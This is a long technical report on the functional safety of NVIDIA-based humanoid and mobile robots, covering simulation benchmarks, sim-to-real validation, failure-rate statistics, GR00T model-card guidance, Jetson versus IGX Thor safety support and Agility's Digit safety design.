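At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking, the robot stops 0.9 seconds after the worker appears. The gap shrinks by about 1.7 metres, which leaves 1.3 metres, and the run passes. The maker has learned that the robot should slow down at that corner, and can confirm this with a few real runs using a dummy.

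Toyota Material Handling has used NVIDIA's software similarly. According to The Robot Report, the company simulated its mobile robots alongside human workers to refine the robots' algorithms before deployment.

### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets developers compare robot policies. NVIDIA's open-source framework Isaac Lab-Arena lets them write such tests and run them at scale. NVIDIA's partner Lightwheel has adapted two widely used academic benchmarks to the framework, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks), according to the framework's release notes. *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab* (O'Shei, November 2026) describes the addition of two-armed tasks such as folding, tool use and fitting parts together. The company RLWRLD (2026) announced DexBench, a project with NVIDIA to develop industry standards for humanoid AI.

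NVIDIA researchers led *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), which used Isaac Lab to test five robot policies on 120 pick-and-place tasks, with ten attempts at each. The robot was a single arm at a table. To make new scenes quickly, RoboLab uses a language model to propose a layout, then lets it settle under gravity in Isaac Sim for 300 steps. If an object moves more than about 2 centimetres, the language model revises the layout. A robot maker could use a similar method to generate cluttered warehouse aisles.

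The best policy completed 28% of the attempts, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed 7.2%. Docca reported in November that NVIDIA's newer model, GR00T 2, ranked among the top three on the benchmarks RoboLab, RoboDojo, RoboCasa365 (a larger version of RoboCasa) and MolmoSpaces.

RoboLab's main score is task success, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. It also logs gripper collisions, dropped objects and attempts to pick up the wrong thing, which could help a safety engineer. But it doesn't record how hard a collision was, and its tabletop scenes contain no people. None of the benchmarks that NVIDIA promotes appears to score contact force or separation from people. Developers could measure both by adding their own metrics to Isaac Lab-Arena.

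Research from outside NVIDIA has come closer to measuring safety. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) counts collisions as a simulated robot follows written directions to a destination. It found that collisions could be predicted from outside the robot's policy but not from within it, and that the policy's alternative moves rarely included a safe one. This supports using a separate stopping function like the one Halos provides, since choosing a different move from the policy's suggestions would often not help.

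*SafeStage* (2026) covers unsafe actions before, during and after a handling task. Its automatic scoring caught about 99% of the violations that human reviewers identified in 240 simulated runs, although reviewers watching a video can miss a brief contact. *HRIBench* (2026) simulates people and robots working together and accounts for the clearance between them. However, it only approximates contact and comes with a warning not to treat it as a real-world safety evaluation.

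A simulator's own contact data is a more reliable basis for scoring simulated runs than an AI model that watches them and flags the dangerous ones. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used clips of safe movement, collisions with objects and collisions with people to test models that interpret images. The models' answers often looked plausible but did not match the physical contact, especially when the robot hit its surroundings.

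*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed safety measurements. It adds safety limits to LIBERO and RoboCasa365 without changing the tasks, and tests several NVIDIA models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Safety-related measures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, by Yang and colleagues | Picking and placing on a table | Log of gripper collisions, drops and wrong grasps |
| LIBERO and RoboCasa, original scoring | Tabletop and kitchen work | None in the main score |
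| *Successful but Unsafe* | Following directions through a building | Collisions |
| *SafeStage* | Handling objects on instruction | Unsafe actions before, during and after the task |
| *HRIBench* | Working with a person | Clearance and approximate contact |
| SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues | Tabletop and kitchen work, no people | Contact force, disturbed objects, tilt, slipping, joint torque and self-collision |

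### Robots that finish the task but break a limit

Fan and colleagues count a run as unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. They borrowed the contact limit of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for contact between robots and people. A run also fails if the robot moves a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres or tilts what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees, unless the task requires it. The table shows the results for NVIDIA's models.

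| Model | Benchmark | Task success | Runs that broke a limit | Successful runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | LIBERO | 97.1% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy-2B | LIBERO | 95.2% | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa365 | 47.2% | 59.3% | 55.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | RoboCasa365 | 53.6% | 49.0% | 45.9% |

NVIDIA's models were typical. All 15 policies with more than 90% success on LIBERO broke a limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. In the kitchen tasks, the policy with the highest success rate completed 81.9% of its runs but stayed within the limits in only 50.1%, about the same as policies that completed far fewer. The tests did not include GR00T 2.

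The "unsafe" label includes minor events, such as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres, so the researchers also measured how far each run exceeded its limits. Averaged over the policies, 7.1% of LIBERO runs succeeded but either reached the most severe level (400 newtons for contact) or had the arm hit itself. For one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so the task or the limit may be flawed. *SafeStage* avoids that problem by keeping only tasks that a robot can complete safely.

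*VLSA* (2025) had criticized the original LIBERO for lacking safety-critical scenarios, because objects rarely collide with the arm, and built a harder version with more obstacles. The two results are compatible because a robot can still press too hard or disturb its surroundings in scenes with few obvious hazards, and LIBERO's original scoring measures neither.

The force figures are less certain than the success rates. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind these two benchmarks, calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out brief impacts. On LIBERO, the typical run over the force limit stayed above it for a single control step, and the engine represents such brief impacts worst. The researchers also tested a real arm, though with only some of the safety measures, and 4 of its 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

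Simulated safety scores can help train a safer robot. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. Training on 607 pairs raised the average share of runs within the safety limits from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A robot maker could use the same method with near misses at a blind corner.

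### Do simulated results match real robots?

Most comparisons test whether the policy that does best in simulation also does best on a real robot. Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab scores with those from RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots, and found that both ranked the four policies they had in common in the same order. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a simulator with no predictive value would match the real order by chance about 4% of the time. The correlation between the scores was only 0.68 (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). With four data points, the usual 95% range around that figure is very wide, from about −0.8 to 0.99.

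*RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical robot in RoboArena with generated video, the approach that Cosmos also uses. Its scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with the real results, and agreement improved with more trials. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.94 to 0.998, so this is much stronger evidence, at least for ranking policies by how well they complete tasks. The comparison took 100 hours on one graphics processor.

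Other results are more mixed. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 with real tests, but the correlation for the same policies in another simulator, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better after developers briefly retrain the policies on its images. A maker therefore can't assume that one simulator's good record applies to another. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated results against real ones for only three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

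A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give inaccurate scores. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies attempted four tasks, and simulated success was lower than real success in all eight comparisons. One policy averaged 41% in simulation and 50% in reality, and the other averaged 43.5% and 55%. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reported slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality on its four tasks. Such biases matter little to a developer choosing between policies, but they matter a great deal for safety, because a simulator that overstates performance could pass a robot whose real stopping distance is too long.

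Soft objects are even harder to simulate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested toy packing, rope routing and block pushing, with 16 to 27 attempts for each saved version of a policy. Simulated and real success rates generally rose and fell together during training, but for some policies the rates differed. O'Shei gives a plausible explanation for why contact causes trouble, which is that a policy that succeeds in a clean simulation may jam or drop a part on a robot with loose gears and delayed sensors. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) adds that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by optimizing its simulated score.

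*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that the correlation between simulated and real results becomes unstable, and so a poor measure of a simulator, when the policies tested are all about equally good. This will be a common problem, because robots ready for sale should all have high success rates. The paper argues for checking a simulator against paired real measurements instead of judging it by how realistic it looks.

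The larger gap is that these comparisons measure task success, not whether a simulated humanoid stops in the same distance as the real one or hits a dummy with the same force. A simulator could rank eight policies correctly by how well they stack cans and still use the wrong friction for a rubber foot on a dusty floor. To rely on the blind-corner test, a maker would have to measure real stops with different boxes and floors, then check that the simulator predicts them.

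Real trials alone would not be enough either. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically compare policies with only 20 to 30 real trials. If a robot stopped correctly in all 30, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. The paper's method combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate limits on real performance, while allowing for simulator error. This is a more promising basis for safety evidence than simulation alone, but the limits still depend on the real trials being typical of the site.

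### What three million hours without a failure would show

The 3/*n* rule for test entries at the loading dock has an equivalent for hours of operation. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*λN*). Setting this to 5% gives *λN* = 2.996, so with no failures in *N* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. Showing a rate below the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

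One robot would need 342 years to run the 3,000,000 hours required for SIL 2. With 4,096 simulated robots running at real-time speed, it would take 3,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 732 hours, or about 30 days. SIL 3 would take ten times as long. A single dangerous failure would raise the SIL 2 requirement to about 4.7 million hours, which would take the simulated robots 48 days. If the maker changes the software, the hours already run no longer apply to the new version, and a cautious maker would start again.

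Most of those hours would be spent simulating empty aisles. If a robot meets ten workers an hour, 3 million hours include 30 million encounters, and the maker could simulate just those. At ten seconds per encounter, the same 4,096 robots would finish in about 20 hours.

So a maker with enough computers could produce an impressively low failure rate over a weekend, but that rate would cover only failures the simulator can reproduce. The real rate also includes those it can't. Suppose 3 million simulated hours without a dangerous failure put the rate of reproducible failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour, while real lenses in a damp loading bay cause 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour in a way that nobody modelled. The total would be at least five times the SIL 2 limit, and another billion simulated hours would not reveal the problem.

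The runs also have to be varied. If the simulator has 40 models of workers and none kneels, 30 million encounters provide no evidence about a kneeling worker. The runs also can't show how often the detector misses real people if it finds synthetic ones more easily, perhaps because their outlines are cleaner. It might miss one synthetic worker in 100 million but one real worker in 10,000, the rate in the earlier example.

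Hardware-in-the-loop testing would include some of the faults missing from pure simulation, such as a chip that slows down when it overheats. But it would require running 4,096 controllers for a month. At NVIDIA's list price for the compact T5000 module, the controllers would cost about $22.5 million, not counting the machines that generate the images. A more realistic plan would use pure simulation to find the most dangerous encounters, then repeat a few thousand of them on real controllers.

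Even in a small simulation, one run in which the robot falls on a worker is enough reason for engineers to revise the design, provided that a real test or careful analysis confirms the fault. A simulation that finds no failures gives much weaker evidence about the robot's safety.

### Halos Infra and the comparison with cars

In June 2026, NVIDIA's Halos Infra tools were available but not yet for use in safety applications, the same restriction the company placed on its robotics middleware. NVIDIA did not list the tools, but the name suggests they are the software for developing and validating robots in a data centre. NVIDIA does not appear to have changed their status by early December.

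The restriction is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the launch, since NVIDIA offers Isaac Sim for validating the building-camera blueprint, which is itself safety software. A maker can reasonably use the simulator to look for faults. But if Isaac Sim is one of the Halos Infra tools, the maker should not expect a certifier to accept the simulator's results without separate evidence that it is suitable for that use.

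IEC 61508 requires such evidence for software tools. Its requirements are stricter for tools that help produce the final software than for those that only test it, because a faulty production tool can create a defect rather than just miss one. NVIDIA's simulators serve as both kinds of tool when a maker trains a policy in them and then tests it there. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the robot may learn to stop in a way that works only on that floor, and it will then pass the simulated test. Testing with a different physics engine or on a real floor would be a more independent check.

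Simulation has an established role in Halos for vehicles, but driving is easier to simulate for safety purposes than humanoid work. A car should touch nothing except the road, so its simulator mostly has to get positions, speeds and sensor images right. A humanoid touches things all day, so its simulator also has to model contact well enough to distinguish a firm grip on a box from a crushed hand. Car makers can also check their simulators against recordings from large numbers of cars on the road, while humanoid makers have far fewer working robots to record.

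## Developer documentation: safety guidance for GR00T and Jetson Thor

When moving a robot policy from simulation to a real robot, a developer using NVIDIA's models relies on the company's model cards (short documents that list a model's uses, limits and tests), licences, tutorials and support forum. At a small company without a safety department, these may be the only safety guidance anyone reads. NVIDIA uses them to make the developer responsible for safety but gives little advice on how to achieve it. The computer that NVIDIA recommends for running GR00T also appears to lack functional-safety support.

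### What the GR00T model cards cover

NVIDIA's clearest warning is about GR00T N1.6, the version before the current N1.7. *Safety & Security*, its safety card, describes the model as "not tested or intended for use in mission critical applications that require functional safety". Developers who use it that way do so at their own risk and have to add any guardrails themselves. *GR00T N1 2B* gives the same warning for the first model, although NVIDIA's research summary, *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*, described humanoids from Fourier and 1X using that model for two-handed household tasks.

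The warning is reasonable because a humanoid's stopping function shouldn't depend on a robot policy. A maker can still use GR00T in a factory if another system protects the people there. The card doesn't describe what that system should be.

NVIDIA's *Explainability*, a companion card for N1.6, lists three technical risks. The model may perform poorly in changing surroundings, it may be hard to integrate at a particular site, and it supports only some robot bodies. NVIDIA's examples of changing surroundings are furniture, objects and lighting, but not people. Its remedy for the first risk is to add moving obstacles to the training data. The card's performance measures include whether the robot hits other objects, but NVIDIA gives no results for them. NVIDIA also answers "Yes" to whether the model met prescribed quality standards, without naming them.

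NVIDIA released N1.7 in early access in April 2026. In the launch post, NVIDIA (2026) called the model "Factory-floor ready", explaining that its commercial licence allows production use. The forum announcement, NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS*, also presents the licence as removing a barrier to deployment. The licence is not evidence that the model is safe in a factory, and neither announcement includes safety guidance.

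In a copy of the main N1.7 card that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, NVIDIA makes users responsible for safe integration and tells them to add guardrails and other safety mechanisms before deployment. It also calls for further tests with data from the intended use, following the V-model, an engineering method in which every requirement has a matching test, from a single component up to the complete robot. This is sound advice, and the V-model is common in functional-safety work, but a developer still has to find out which requirements apply to a humanoid and how to test them. The main card doesn't repeat the functional-safety warning and refers readers to separate cards on safety and explainability.

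| Model or document | Licence | What NVIDIA tells developers about safety |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | Permissive | Not tested or intended for uses that require functional safety |
| GR00T N1.6 | NSCL V1, an NVIDIA licence | Same warning; use is at the developer's own risk |
| GR00T N1.7, early-access card | NVIDIA Open Model License | Add guardrails and test for the intended use |
| GR00T N1.7, version adapted to move an apple | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | Test for the intended use and check industry requirements |
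| GR00T 1.7, developer walkthrough | Apache 2.0 | No safety step |
| GR00T 2 | Not announced by mid-November 2026 | No safety guidance in the launch post |

"1.7" and "N1.7" are the same model. A maker should check which licence came with its copy, because the terms differ. Apache 2.0 places no restrictions on how a robot maker uses the model and disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows. N1.7 contains a smaller NVIDIA model that interprets images and instructions. Under the terms in NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, anyone who disables that model's safety guardrails without a similar replacement loses the right to use it. This condition is of limited help to a robot maker, because NVIDIA leaves GR00T users to build the robot's guardrails.

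NVIDIA planned to release GR00T 2's code and model weights in December 2026. The licence was still missing on 18 November, according to *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026). On 1 December, NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its new open models. Nexuni is testing it for laundry handling and Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, according to Docca.

Some outside developers give more specific advice than NVIDIA does. *GR00T N1.7*, the model card for an outside developer's adaptation to a pair of YAM robot arms, limits the model to research and evaluation on that equipment. It rules out use near people without a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on the robot.

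### From demonstrations to a working robot

NVIDIA explains how to adapt GR00T 1.7 in a developer walkthrough. The example robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, stands at a shelf and moves an apple onto a plate. The developer does the following:

1. Build the scene in simulation.
2. Record about 400 demonstrations by steering the simulated robot with a virtual-reality headset.
3. Convert the recordings to the format that GR00T uses.
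4. Train the model on them for 20,000 steps, leaving its language component unchanged.
5. Run the trained policy in simulation and measure how often it succeeds.

The final measurement scores whether the robot completed the task and whether the apple moved. NVIDIA's sample output shows 100% on both, from a single attempt. NVIDIA recommends 100 attempts for a representative success rate, or 1,000 for a stronger estimate. Neither score accounts for whether the robot hits someone on the way to the plate.

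A developer could fairly easily place a simulated worker beside the shelf and add the same measurements as in the blind-corner test. Developers tend to copy tutorials, so a third score for contact with people would probably reach more of them than a paragraph in a model card.

NVIDIA lists Jetson Thor as the computer for the deployment stage. The walkthrough doesn't mention that a robot working near people might need IGX Thor or a separate safety controller.

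NVIDIA has also published a version of the model for the same task, trained on 402 demonstrations with a real G1. *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes this version as ready for commercial use and says that NVIDIA evaluated it on a physical robot, but gives no success rate and no guidance on keeping people out of the robot's reach.

### Does Jetson Thor support functional safety?

NVIDIA's own statements conflict on whether Jetson Thor supports functional safety. On its GR00T page, NVIDIA writes that Jetson AGX Thor "comes with integrated functional safety". But a developer who asked for failure rates on NVIDIA's forum, in *Request for TA1090SA-A1 NDA and datasheet & Functional Safety documents*, was told that Jetson Thor does not support it and to use IGX Thor instead. The developer was analysing a Thor chip for a vehicle's central computer, and a later reply suggested NVIDIA's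 forum for cars.

NVIDIA's product pages support the forum reply, which is weak evidence by itself. NVIDIA lists no functional-safety features in its Jetson Thor specifications, but on the same page it names functional safety as a feature of IGX. A robot maker should assume that Jetson Thor has no functional-safety support unless NVIDIA provides a safety manual and failure rates for it.

NVIDIA once supported functional safety on a Jetson computer. NVIDIA's *Jetson Safety Extension* describes a software package for the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, an earlier module with a pair of small processors that checked each other, self-tests for hidden faults, and support for an external safety microcontroller. The package added error reporting, an application note and an analysis of how the chip could fail. TÜV SÜD had assessed the chip against the road-vehicle standard, and a TÜV Rheinland report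 on the application note was in progress. NVIDIA has since discontinued the package and now directs customers to IGX.

The next generation, Jetson AGX Orin, had no equivalent. According to a reply in the forum thread *Function Safety*, NVIDIA did not enable functional-safety elements on the commercial modules and would offer them on IGX instead. In March 2024, NVIDIA announced that Jetson Thor's chip would have an integrated functional safety processor, so developers could reasonably have expected the feature to return to Jetson.

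By the time Jetson Thor went on sale, NVIDIA was emphasising a different kind of protection. Maheshwari (2025) explained in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* that a developer can divide the graphics processor into isolated parts, each with its own resources. A person detector could then keep its share of the chip while a language model works on a long instruction. This usefully prevents one program from slowing another, but it doesn't show how often the hardware fails or whether the hardware detects its own faults.

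The phrase "integrated functional safety" may refer to circuits that are physically in the Thor chip, but a maker also needs access to them. In *IGX T5000 EQOS support*, Thomas asked about network connections and was told that the IGX module has a one-gigabit port connected to the Functional Safety Island and that Jetson Thor has no such port. The two products therefore differ in hardware as well as paperwork.

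NVIDIA sells both a Jetson T5000 and an IGX T5000, so a buyer cannot tell which one a humanoid contains if its specification sheet lists only a "Thor T5000".

### Adding a separate safety controller

A maker that already uses Jetson Thor can move the protective functions to other hardware, an arrangement that ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses. For a worker who steps out from behind a rack, it could work like this:

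1. Jetson Thor runs GR00T and sends the desired movements to the robot's balance controller.
2. A safety-rated laser scanner on the robot looks for people and reports to a separate safety controller.
3. When someone comes too close, the safety controller overrides Jetson Thor and orders the robot to stop walking and kneel.
4. The safety controller also expects a regular signal from Jetson Thor. If the signal stops, it gives the same order.
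5. Motor drives with their own safety functions limit the joints' speed throughout.

With this design, Jetson Thor's failure rate does not count towards the failure rate of the stopping function, as long as no fault in Jetson Thor can block the stop. Suppose the scanner has 1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the balance controller and motors 6 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within SIL 2.

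The balance controller is the difficult part. NVIDIA describes Jetson Thor as a computer for both running models and controlling the robot, and in the apple example a trained policy keeps the robot upright. If that policy runs on Jetson Thor, the maker would have to put at least a simple kneeling program on another processor with its own power supply, and show that the program can take over mid-step.

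A laser scanner also has blind spots because it usually scans a single flat plane, often near the floor. It might detect a worker's shins but miss an arm reaching across a table. The maker may need several sensors, or a rule that the robot's arms move slowly whenever anyone is nearby.

The other option is to replace the Jetson module with an IGX T5000. It fits the same circuit boards but still needs a safety microcontroller, and the maker would have to repeat much of its testing. For a robot already in production, a separate controller could be the smaller change. For a new design, IGX Thor is probably the better choice because NVIDIA supplies the failure analysis.

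### What comes with the June 2026 reference humanoid

On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced an open humanoid design that combines Jetson Thor and GR00T with a Unitree H2 Plus body and five-fingered hands made by Sharpa. Unitree is due to sell it from late 2026. The first users are to include Stanford, ETH Zurich, UC San Diego and the research institute Ai2.

It is nearly 6 feet tall and weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If its centre of mass falls 0.8 metres, it releases 68 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 533 joules, more than twice the figure for Agile Robots' smaller humanoid. Its arm joints can produce up to 120 newton-metres of torque, which is a steady push of 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 newtons at 0.6 metres from the joint. This is the contact limit that Fan and colleagues used in their simulated safety tests, and a swinging arm could hit much harder.

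The only protective feature in NVIDIA's hardware list is an emergency stop on the remote control, "for quickly disengaging the robot safely". NVIDIA does not explain whether the robot falls or lowers itself when someone presses the button. A laboratory should also find out whether the robot stops when it loses the radio signal, because if it doesn't, the button might fail when someone needs it.

An emergency stop is a backup for other safeguards, because it works only if a person is watching, recognises the danger and presses the button in time. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second reaches someone half a metre away in half a second, probably before the operator has reacted.

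This can be enough for research if the laboratory keeps people out of the robot's reach while it is running, hangs it from a support frame for early tests and trains its operators. Universities commonly take such precautions, but NVIDIA's announcement contains no advice about them. The lack of advice will matter more if a start-up bases a product on the design, which is easier to do because the reference design is open. NVIDIA also plans to support the smaller Unitree G1 with the same platform.

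### How a fault-free computer can run a harmful policy

A robot running GR00T can hurt someone even if its hardware works perfectly, because of how the policy chooses the robot's movements.

In GR00T N1.7, a vision and language component with about 2 billion parameters turns camera images and an instruction into an internal description of what to do. A second network uses that description and the joint readings to refine random numbers into a short sequence of movements in a few steps (four in NVIDIA's timing tests). During training, the model learns to produce movements like those in its demonstrations.

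In the apple task, the 402 demonstrations show a hand carrying an apple to a plate. If none of them shows a person reaching for the same plate, the policy has no example of waiting when a worker does so, and it may continue along the usual path even though the cameras, memory and motors all work correctly. Running the same calculation on two processors and comparing the results would not help, because both would calculate the same harmful movement.

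Because of the random starting point, the same image and instruction can produce slightly different movements each time. A robot that passes a worker safely once may touch them on the next attempt, so a tester has to repeat each scene many times.

GR00T also reacts with a delay. NVIDIA measured 94 milliseconds for N1.7 to produce new movements on Jetson Thor with its fastest software, and 145 milliseconds with ordinary software. If the robot and a worker approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by about 24 centimetres in 94 milliseconds. The model plans several movements at a time, so if the robot carries out half a second of them before using a new image, the gap shrinks by another 1.3 metres. These delays are acceptable for moving apples, but they are another reason to have a separate stopping function.

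N1.7 also has no dedicated way to refuse an order. It outputs only numbers for the motors, so it can't reply that it won't help, as a chatbot can. The closest equivalent is to stay still, which a developer could teach by recording demonstrations in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction and doesn't move. NVIDIA's walkthrough includes no such demonstrations, and even a model trained on them might not stay still when the danger is one they didn't cover.

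### What experiments have measured

The evaluation section of the N1.7 card covers 57 simulated tasks, along with real-robot tests such as packing groceries and passing objects between robots. NVIDIA measured success rates automatically in simulation and used human observers in the laboratory for the real robots. The section lists no test with a dangerous instruction or with a person in the robot's way.

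The closest evidence for GR00T comes from the simulated safety tests by Fan and colleagues. On LIBERO, about 77% of N1.6's runs and 70% of N1.7's succeeded without breaking any limit. These figures are each model's success rate multiplied by the share of its successes that broke no limit (0.971 × 0.794 for N1.6 and 0.942 × 0.745 for N1.7).

The newer model therefore did somewhat worse on that benchmark. This may be due to how the researchers adapted each version to the tasks rather than to the models themselves. In its launch post for N1.7, NVIDIA calls the upgrade from N1.6 "a drop-in swap". That may be true of the software, but safety results for one version may not apply to the next, so a maker needs to repeat the tests after each upgrade.

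Those experiments tested how roughly a robot handles ordinary work, with no people present and no dangerous orders, so they don't show whether it would block a fire exit when told to.

A test of dangerous orders needs a control, because a robot that fails to carry out an order may just be clumsy. Suppose a policy carries out 10 of 100 dangerous orders. A tester could pair each of the 100 with a harmless order that requires nearly the same movement, such as stacking boxes beside the fire exit instead of in front of it. If the policy completes 90 of the harmless orders, it is distinguishing them from the dangerous ones. If it completes only 10, it completed few dangerous orders because of poor ability.

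As models improve, a robot's clumsiness provides less protection against dangerous orders. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易玉琴, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations, and 95% after five demonstrations of each. A policy that once failed to carry out most dangerous orders might succeed after an upgrade, even if its ability to recognize danger had not changed.

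If a robot carried out none of 300 independent dangerous orders in a test, it could still carry out as many as 1% of such orders, by the 3/*n* rule. The result would apply only to orders like those in the test, so a maker should separately test the robot's safety around people, using a dummy and measuring force and distance.

### Who checks the consequences of an action?

The Halos components that NVIDIA has described respond to faults and to where people are. None of them predicts an action's consequences and blocks the action if they would be harmful, so they would let a robot put a container of solvent beside a heater in an empty room.

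GR00T 2 is a world action model, which NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* defines as a model that learns how the world is likely to change as well as which actions a robot can take. As it plans a movement, GR00T 2 also predicts what the cameras will see next. Another program might eventually use these predictions to cancel a movement before it begins, for example if they showed a gripper closing on someone's fingers.

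NVIDIA has not announced such a check, and building one would be difficult. The program would have to recognise harm in a generated image, and the research on collision grounding found that models that interpret images do poorly at judging physical contact. The prediction could also contain the same error as the plan, because if GR00T 2 fails to detect the fingers, it will presumably leave them out of the predicted image too.

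A larger reasoning model could check orders at an earlier stage. According to 易玉琴, GR00T 2 can work under one that divides a job into steps and checks progress. That model could reject a dangerous order before the robot moves, when there is time to reason, but it would be too slow to supervise each movement. 易玉琴 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision on a set of robot tasks, long enough for a worker to walk about 30 metres.

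There is a good case for leaving these checks to the robot maker. The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the robot is holding, and NVIDIA doesn't know whether a customer's cup contains water or acid. The maker knows the robot's strength and can ask the customer about the site. The maker also changes the model by training it on new demonstrations, which could weaken any cautious behaviour NVIDIA built in. A supplier also couldn't test a promise of safe behaviour for every robot.

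This argument is weaker for hazards that are much the same everywhere, such as blocking an exit, dropping a load from a height or closing a gripper on a hand. NVIDIA could test each version of GR00T for these hazards and publish the results and test scenes with it. Makers would still have to test their own robots, but they would have a starting point and could see whether a new version was worse than the one it replaced. NVIDIA already has the tools to do this in Isaac Lab-Arena. On 1 December, NVIDIA also announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing the risks of AI models, but presented it as a tool for enterprises and did not mention robots in its summary.

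## Robots in use: Agility's Digit and other adopters

Agility's warehouse humanoid, Digit, is the closest thing to a working test of Halos for Robotics, because Agility was the first company to announce that it would build parts of the system into a robot and already has robots at customers' sites. Those robots work behind physical barriers and don't contain the Halos parts. The first model with NVIDIA's safety computer, Digit 5, should reach customers in 2027.

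### How Digit's safety functions developed

Agility was working on Digit's safety functions years before NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed, which created a new hazard.

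Agility next put a safety controller inside Digit, a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Agility also gave the robot a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt. Digit makes this stop if it loses its connection or someone presses the stop button. The stop signals travel over FSoE, one of the industrial protocols that IGX Thor also supports.

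None of these functions detects people, so Agility decided that they could not guarantee the safety of anyone nearby. It has therefore put every Digit in the field inside a workcell, an area separated from employees by barriers.

Removing the barriers around robots is a commercial aim as well as a technical one, because workcells take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If Diez meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

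### What Digit 5 should do when someone approaches

Agility describes its aim as cooperative safety, meaning that the robot works in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without relying on barriers. From the descriptions that Agility and NVIDIA have published, the human-detection system should work roughly like this:

1. Cameras and other sensors monitor the area around the robot.
2. Agility's own AI algorithms look for people in the sensor data. They run on IGX Thor, with Halos Core as the base safety software.
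3. If someone enters the danger area, an independent safety controller starts a graded response.
4. The robot moves out of the way, stands still or lowers itself into a seated position.

Lights and sounds also warn people when the robot is about to move. In Tangermann's report, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. Agility does not appear to have published the distances that trigger each response, or how long the robot takes to sit down with a full load.

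The seated position makes sense for a heavy two-legged robot. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) lists Digit 5 at 129 kilograms and 1.81 metres tall. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release 129 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 1,010 joules, nearly twice the figure for the Unitree reference humanoid. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility explained that a cooperatively safe robot must recognise a person and then power off parts of itself, which Digit can do without toppling once it is seated.

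These responses keep the robot away from people or make it hold still, but NVIDIA wants humanoids to do more. Quartz quoted Amit Goel, a senior director of product management at the company, as saying that stopping for an obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot". Quartz gave passing tools and sharing a load as examples of real collaboration. Both tasks would require the robot to touch something a person is holding, and Digit 5's announced safety functions don't cover either one.

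### Which parts come from NVIDIA

Agility owns most of the safety design, and NVIDIA supplies the computer and base software for one important part of it.

| Part | Supplier | Digit 4, in use now | Digit 5, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers | Installed at the site | Required | Agility aims to do without them |
| Onboard safety controller | Agility's design | Yes | Yes |
| Human-detection algorithms | Agility | No | Yes |
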